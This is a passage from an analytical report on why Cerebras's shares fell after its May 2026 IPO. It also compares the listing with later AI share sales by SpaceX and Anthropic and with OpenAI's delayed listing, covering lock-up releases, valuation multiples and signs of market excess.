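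EconoTimes, citing CNBC, wrote after the November results that the shares were about 47% below their level at the May debut. That is correct only when measured from the offer price. The shares were down more than two thirds from their first-day close.

### Can the causes be separated?

Only for a few days. When a price jumps within hours of an announcement, the announcement is probably the reason. Five such moves have a reported size:

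- June 23, margin forecast: −10%
- August 13, second-quarter results: −12%
- November 12, third-quarter results and the Microsoft deal: +17%
- December 1, Nvidia collaboration: +26%
- December 4, concern about OpenAI's revenue: −18%

Together these moves would have lowered the price by only about 4%, but the shares fell 66% between the closes on May 14 and December 4. Most of the fall therefore appears to have come from a long run of smaller losses on days without major company news. The calculation is rough because some of the moves took place after hours or during the day, and it leaves out October.

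Insider selling may be one reason for those losses. A single lock-up release, just after the August results, allowed the sale of up to 36.4 million shares, more than were sold in the IPO.

Investors could have allowed for the release from May, when Cerebras published the schedule, but a fund that expects 36 million shares to become available for sale on Friday still has good reason to sell on Thursday. The timing makes it impossible to say how much of the August fall was a reaction to the results and how much was selling ahead of the release. October has the same problem, because two releases of up to 19.4 million shares each came in the weeks after the Ultrafast announcement.

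The shares rose 12.7% on November 11, two days after the last and largest lock-up release. That fits the idea that fear of insider selling had been holding the price down. But the shares then fell to a lower level within two weeks, when no more releases were due, so the lock-ups can't be the whole explanation.

Chip shares also fell generally, which must account for some of the decline. One could measure how much by subtracting the daily change in an index of chip companies from the daily change in Cerebras's shares, then looking at what remained around each announcement and lock-up release. This would not separate the effects of two causes that occurred on the same day.

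Disappointing sales were not the main cause of the fall in the share price. In June, analysts expected non-GAAP revenue of $832 million for 2026, according to S&P Global, and the company now forecasts about $950 million. But investors have become less willing to pay for each dollar of expected sales. At the offer price, they paid about 48 times the revenue that analysts expected for the year. By December 4, they were paying about 25 times the company's higher forecast.

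The longer-term forecasts help to explain why. The analysts surveyed by S&P Global expected revenue of $19.7 billion in 2030, so revenue would have to more than double every year from 2026. OpenAI's 750 megawatts would provide at most a third of that. Even if OpenAI took the full 2 gigawatts at the same prices, it would pay only about $13 to $18 billion a year. Revenue would therefore reach the forecast only if OpenAI bought much more than it has promised or other customers placed orders of a similar size.

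Investors can learn little about whether that will happen from a strong quarter, but a lot from news about OpenAI's finances or its choice of chips. In the first days of December, for example, the Nvidia collaboration added nearly $30 to the share price, and then one report about OpenAI's revenue erased about four fifths of the gain. Prior concluded that the relationship with OpenAI was affecting the share price more than any partnership announced that month.

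## What did the listing show about demand for other AI shares?

The Cerebras IPO showed in May that investors would pay a lot for shares in a new AI company, and two much larger share sales followed. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in June, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised about $81 billion in November. Demand was more dependable than the share prices, which fell below the offer price at all three companies, within about a month at SpaceX and within a week at Anthropic, though Anthropic's recovered. There is little evidence that the Cerebras IPO caused either later sale.

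### Why people called it a test

In early 2026, investors who wanted AI shares could buy Nvidia, or companies such as Google and Microsoft, for which AI was one of several businesses. They could also buy CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power and had listed in March 2025. But few listed companies specialized in AI chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still private. The Next Web's *Cerebras just had the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake* described AI hardware specialists as almost out of reach for public investors until the Cerebras IPO.

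Larger companies were preparing to follow. The rocket company SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI, planned to list in June, and Anthropic and OpenAI were considering listings later in the year. The Next Web put the three companies' combined value at $3 trillion, more than 50 times Cerebras's value at its offer price.

In the newsletter *AI*, Parekh cited a report from The Information that the Cerebras sale would test investors' appetite. Parekh also noted that chip shares had gained $3.8 trillion in market value in six weeks, so the test took place in very favorable conditions.

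The day after the shares began trading, Axios' *Cerebras success could lead to IPO wave* (2026) predicted more AI listings, starting with SpaceX. Jamie Turturici, a Barclays banker who worked on the Cerebras sale, expected this to be the start of a long run of listings, according to the Financial Times' *Wall Street prepares for boom in tech IPOs after Cerebras’ success*. Magdalena Heinrich of Bank of America thought US companies could raise nearly $90 billion in IPOs in 2026, according to *Cerebras IPO boosts expectations for more tech IPOs*. Dealogic data cited in the same article suggest that SpaceX and the AI labs could push the total past the 2021 record of $156 billion.

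Nick Smith of Renaissance Capital was more cautious. He told Morningstar that the AI market "can turn on a dime", which could explain why Cerebras was selling shares while conditions were good and before bigger names overshadowed it. Morningstar also cited Figma, a maker of design software, as a warning. Investors had rushed to buy its shares at its IPO the previous year, and the shares had since fallen more than 80%.

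The forecasts of a wave of IPOs were right about the amount raised. Cerebras, SpaceX and Anthropic alone raised about $173 billion, more than the whole US IPO market did in 2021. But SpaceX and Anthropic raised 96% of that, so the total is weak evidence that smaller AI companies could sell shares.

### The AI listings compared

The table includes the Chinese companies only for their first-day changes. The figures for SpaceX and Cerebras include the extra shares that their banks bought.

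| Company and business | First day of trading | Raised | First-day change | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, AI cloud | March 28, 2025, Nasdaq | $1.5 billion | 0% | More than four times the offer price in June 2025, then less than half that peak by December |
| Moore Threads, chips | December 5, 2025, Shanghai | $1.1 billion | +425% | – |
| MetaX, chips | December 17, 2025, Shanghai | $0.6 billion | +693% | – |
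| Biren, chips | January 2, 2026, Hong Kong | $0.7 billion | +76% | – |
| Zhipu, AI models | January 8, 2026, Hong Kong | $0.6 billion | +13% | – |
| MiniMax, AI models | January 9, 2026, Hong Kong | $0.6 billion | +109% | – |
| Cerebras, chips and AI cloud | May 14, 2026, Nasdaq | $6.4 billion | +68% | 43% below the offer price on December 4 |
| SpaceX, rockets and AI | June 2026, Nasdaq | $85.7 billion | up, probably by at least 9% | About a sixth or more below the offer price on September 4 |
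| Anthropic, AI models | November 19, 2026, Nasdaq | $81.3 billion | +17% | At least 17% above the offer price on December 4 |

The SpaceX first-day figure is an estimate. *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market* (Combs, 2026) reported on June 23 that the shares had lost all their gains since their debut. They had briefly touched $147.11 that morning, still 9% above the $135 offer price.

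CoreWeave's IPO shows how much investor sentiment had changed before Cerebras listed. The company sought $47 to $55 a share but sold at $40, and the stock closed its first day at that price. Three months later the shares had more than quadrupled. Investors who bought Cerebras at $185 had seen both that rise and CoreWeave's later loss of more than half its value.

The Shanghai gains are a poor comparison, because companies that list there often sell their shares for well below what traders will pay. In Hong Kong, Zhipu and MiniMax, which also develop AI models, offered shares to the public ten months before Anthropic did. The BBC nonetheless described Anthropic as the first purely AI-focused company to do so, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

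### Would investors buy?

Investors would buy other AI shares even in a bad market. Anthropic increased its sale from 825 million shares to 980 million (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). It began trading on a day when worries about AI pushed the main US indexes to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Market conditions were worse than those Cerebras had faced in May, when chip shares were soaring.

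OpenAI's fundraising suggests that demand has limits. In the week of Anthropic's debut, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Less than two weeks later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had lowered its targets for a private funding round because investors had shown less interest than it expected. It now wanted at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion it had sought in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Private investors can't sell as easily as shareholders in a listed company, so they may demand a lower price, but Altman's statement was still too broad.

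### What price would they pay?

Cerebras sold its shares for 54% more than the middle of its first price range. Anthropic set a range of $70 to $78 and sold at $83, 12% above the middle. Its shares also rose much less than Cerebras's on the first day, so its offer price was closer to what the market would pay. But Anthropic sold so many more shares that the total gap between the offer price and the first close was about $13.7 billion, three times the $4.3 billion at Cerebras.

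Anthropic was also much cheaper than Cerebras relative to revenue. Its revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. Its fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion was about 22 times that quarter's annualized revenue. Cerebras, also fully diluted, was worth about 73 times the annualized revenue of its last quarter before the IPO. Even at the December 4 share price, its multiple was about 38.

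In May, investors paid more than three times as much for each dollar of Cerebras's sales as they later paid for Anthropic's, possibly in part because they had so few other AI specialists to choose from. This comparison is a little unfair to Cerebras because it leaves out the company's large backlog, though most of that backlog depends on OpenAI.

### Did the prices last?

SpaceX shares peaked above $225. They fell to $134 on July 15, just below the offer price, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026). The article linked the fall to profit-taking, the high valuation, worries about interest rates and $25 billion of new debt. Holloway (2026) reported in *SpaceX IPO Share Price Slumps Over 50% From Its Peak* that the shares were more than 50% below their peak by early September. This implies a price of about $113 or less.

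SpaceX and Cerebras both lost much of their early gains before most insiders could sell. Brown (2026) wrote in *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO, spiked above $225* that a lock-up ending on August 6 could more than quadruple the number of SpaceX shares available for trading. The shares had fallen below their $135 IPO price three weeks before that date. Some holders may have sold early because they expected the extra supply, but the simpler explanation is that the first buyers paid too much.

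Anthropic's price was less stable at first, but it has held up better. The shares reached $115 during their first few days, then fell to $75.61 on November 24 before closing that day at $81.91, below the $83 offer price, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). Three days later they were back at about $92, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic Shares Jump 11% Back Above $83 IPO Price*. On December 4 they rose more than 4% to a record, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen am Freitag* (2026), so they must have been above the first-day close of just over $97.

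Two weeks is too short to say that Anthropic's price has lasted. Cerebras was still trading above its offer price more than five weeks after its IPO.

### Where SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI stand

SpaceX listed at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, the highest of any IPO. Its shares then fell, but it was probably still worth well over $1 trillion in late November. 凤凰网's *美股收盘：AI交易强势反弹，纳指涨超2%，Anthropic涨近11%* (2026), which covers trading on November 27, ranked it above Meta by market value.

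Anthropic's last private funding round, in May, valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). At the offer price six months later, it was worth about 55% more. Besides the public sale, seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

Press reports disagree about whether Anthropic or SpaceX had the largest IPO. Stan ranked Anthropic first, since it initially raised $81.3 billion to SpaceX's $75 billion. SpaceX is ahead if its total includes its banks' extra shares, but Anthropic would pass it again if Anthropic's banks fully used their option to buy extra shares. Oreskovic gave Anthropic's proceeds as $79.4 billion, which is probably the amount after the banks' fees.

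OpenAI is still private and expects to list in the first half of 2027. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. But in September, Altman said that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because of its work on safety and alignment (efforts to make AI systems behave as intended), according to Stan (2026) in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and said that markets were not the reason.

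Outsiders can't easily check a motive like that. The valuation in the June report can't be the whole explanation, because by September OpenAI was seeking a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion from private investors. The weak response to its funding round came too late to explain the original decision, but it may affect when OpenAI lists and at what price. A successful IPO would give OpenAI, Cerebras's largest customer, more money to pay for computing capacity.

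### Did Cerebras influence the later sales?

The Cerebras listing probably had little effect on when other AI companies went public. SpaceX was already planning a June listing when Cerebras set its price, and a company can't prepare an offering of that size in a few weeks. If anything, SpaceX influenced Cerebras. According to *Cerebras Leads Crop of IPOs Rushing to Tap Market Before SpaceX*, several companies began their roadshows early in May to get ahead of SpaceX. But Cerebras had submitted its draft to the SEC the previous December, so SpaceX can't be the main reason it listed.

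The bankers' explanations would also have applied if Cerebras had stayed private. They told the Financial Times that the big AI labs needed more money than private investors could provide, and that a listing would make it easier to borrow. Turturici pointed out that newly listed shares had been beating the wider market that year.

An effect on SpaceX's price is more plausible. Investors had ordered far more Cerebras shares than they received, so many fund managers still had money to spend and had recently seen a 68% gain in one day. But the same rise in chip shares could have increased demand for both companies. An account from an investor or banker on the SpaceX sale of an order being raised because of Cerebras would be better evidence than the timing of the two listings.

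By November, Cerebras's share price would have discouraged buyers of other AI shares if it had any effect. Cerebras traded at around $83 the day after Anthropic's debut, less than half its offer price, yet Anthropic had just sold shares above its price range. Investors evidently judged Anthropic on other grounds, such as revenue that had grown 13-fold in a year.

Market-wide causes better explain some of the later price changes. When Anthropic's shares fell on November 24, so did those of the AI cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius, which dropped 8% (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). When Anthropic recovered on November 27, all 30 companies in the main US index of chip shares also rose, and the index gained 4.7%. Anthropic rose more than twice as much, so the market can't account for all of its gain.

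Interest rates have probably mattered less. Investors expected the US central bank to raise its rate in December, and the government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years. Higher rates reduce what future profits are worth today, especially for companies whose income is years away. But an extra percentage point lowers the present value of money due in five years by only about 5%, far too little to explain a fall like Cerebras's.

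### A healthy market or a sign of excess?

The optimistic reading is that public investors began funding real businesses and became better at pricing them. Anthropic's first-day gain was a quarter of Cerebras's, and its shares were cheaper relative to its sales. The next company was still able to raise money after shares in Cerebras and SpaceX fell. The brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive when Anthropic fell below its offer price, according to *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026). Canaccord expected the shares to reach $135 and Wedbush $120.

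Dina reported that another analyst called that fall "the real price discovery". On this view, the first days of trading mostly reflect excitement, and investors only start to work out what a company is worth afterward. Anthropic's fully diluted value changed by roughly $700 billion between its highest and lowest prices in the first four trading days, which supports this view. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause for the drop on November 24. By noon that day, traders had bought and sold almost 500,000 options contracts, which are bets on where the share price will go.

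Some buying also has little to do with a company's prospects. Gerry Fowler, a strategist at the bank UBS, told 凤凰网 that shares could rise without anyone deciding to buy, because some funds automatically buy more when prices fluctuate less. A trader quoted by trend.at attributed part of the rally in early December to short sellers, who bet on falling prices and have to buy shares to close their bets.

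Large losses are weaker evidence of excess than they look. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, stressed that Anthropic was nowhere near profitable. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but Oreskovic reported that most of this came from the accounting for its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Such a charge can grow as a company becomes more valuable. Cerebras recorded a similar one on its promise to sell shares to G42.

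The $26 billion from Anthropic's partners is a better reason for concern. Google and Nvidia supply AI companies with chips, so some of their money may return to them as sales. But the partners' purchases were separate from the public offering, and the $81.3 billion came from investors, most of whom had no such sales to gain.

The strongest argument that AI spending is excessive applies to the whole industry. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) described a worry that AI might never earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centers. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled after a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. If revenue has stopped growing at the best-known AI company, its suppliers may have built too much.

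OpenAI's trouble did not hurt every AI company. On December 4, CoreWeave was down 12% in afternoon trading and Cerebras was down even more, while Anthropic reached a record high. Nvidia fell almost 8%, but it had other problems, including a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly accounts. Investors seem to have concluded that OpenAI was losing ground, perhaps to Anthropic, and not that demand for AI had collapsed.

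For Cerebras, that would be almost as bad, because its contract with OpenAI may stop it from following customers who switch to Anthropic.
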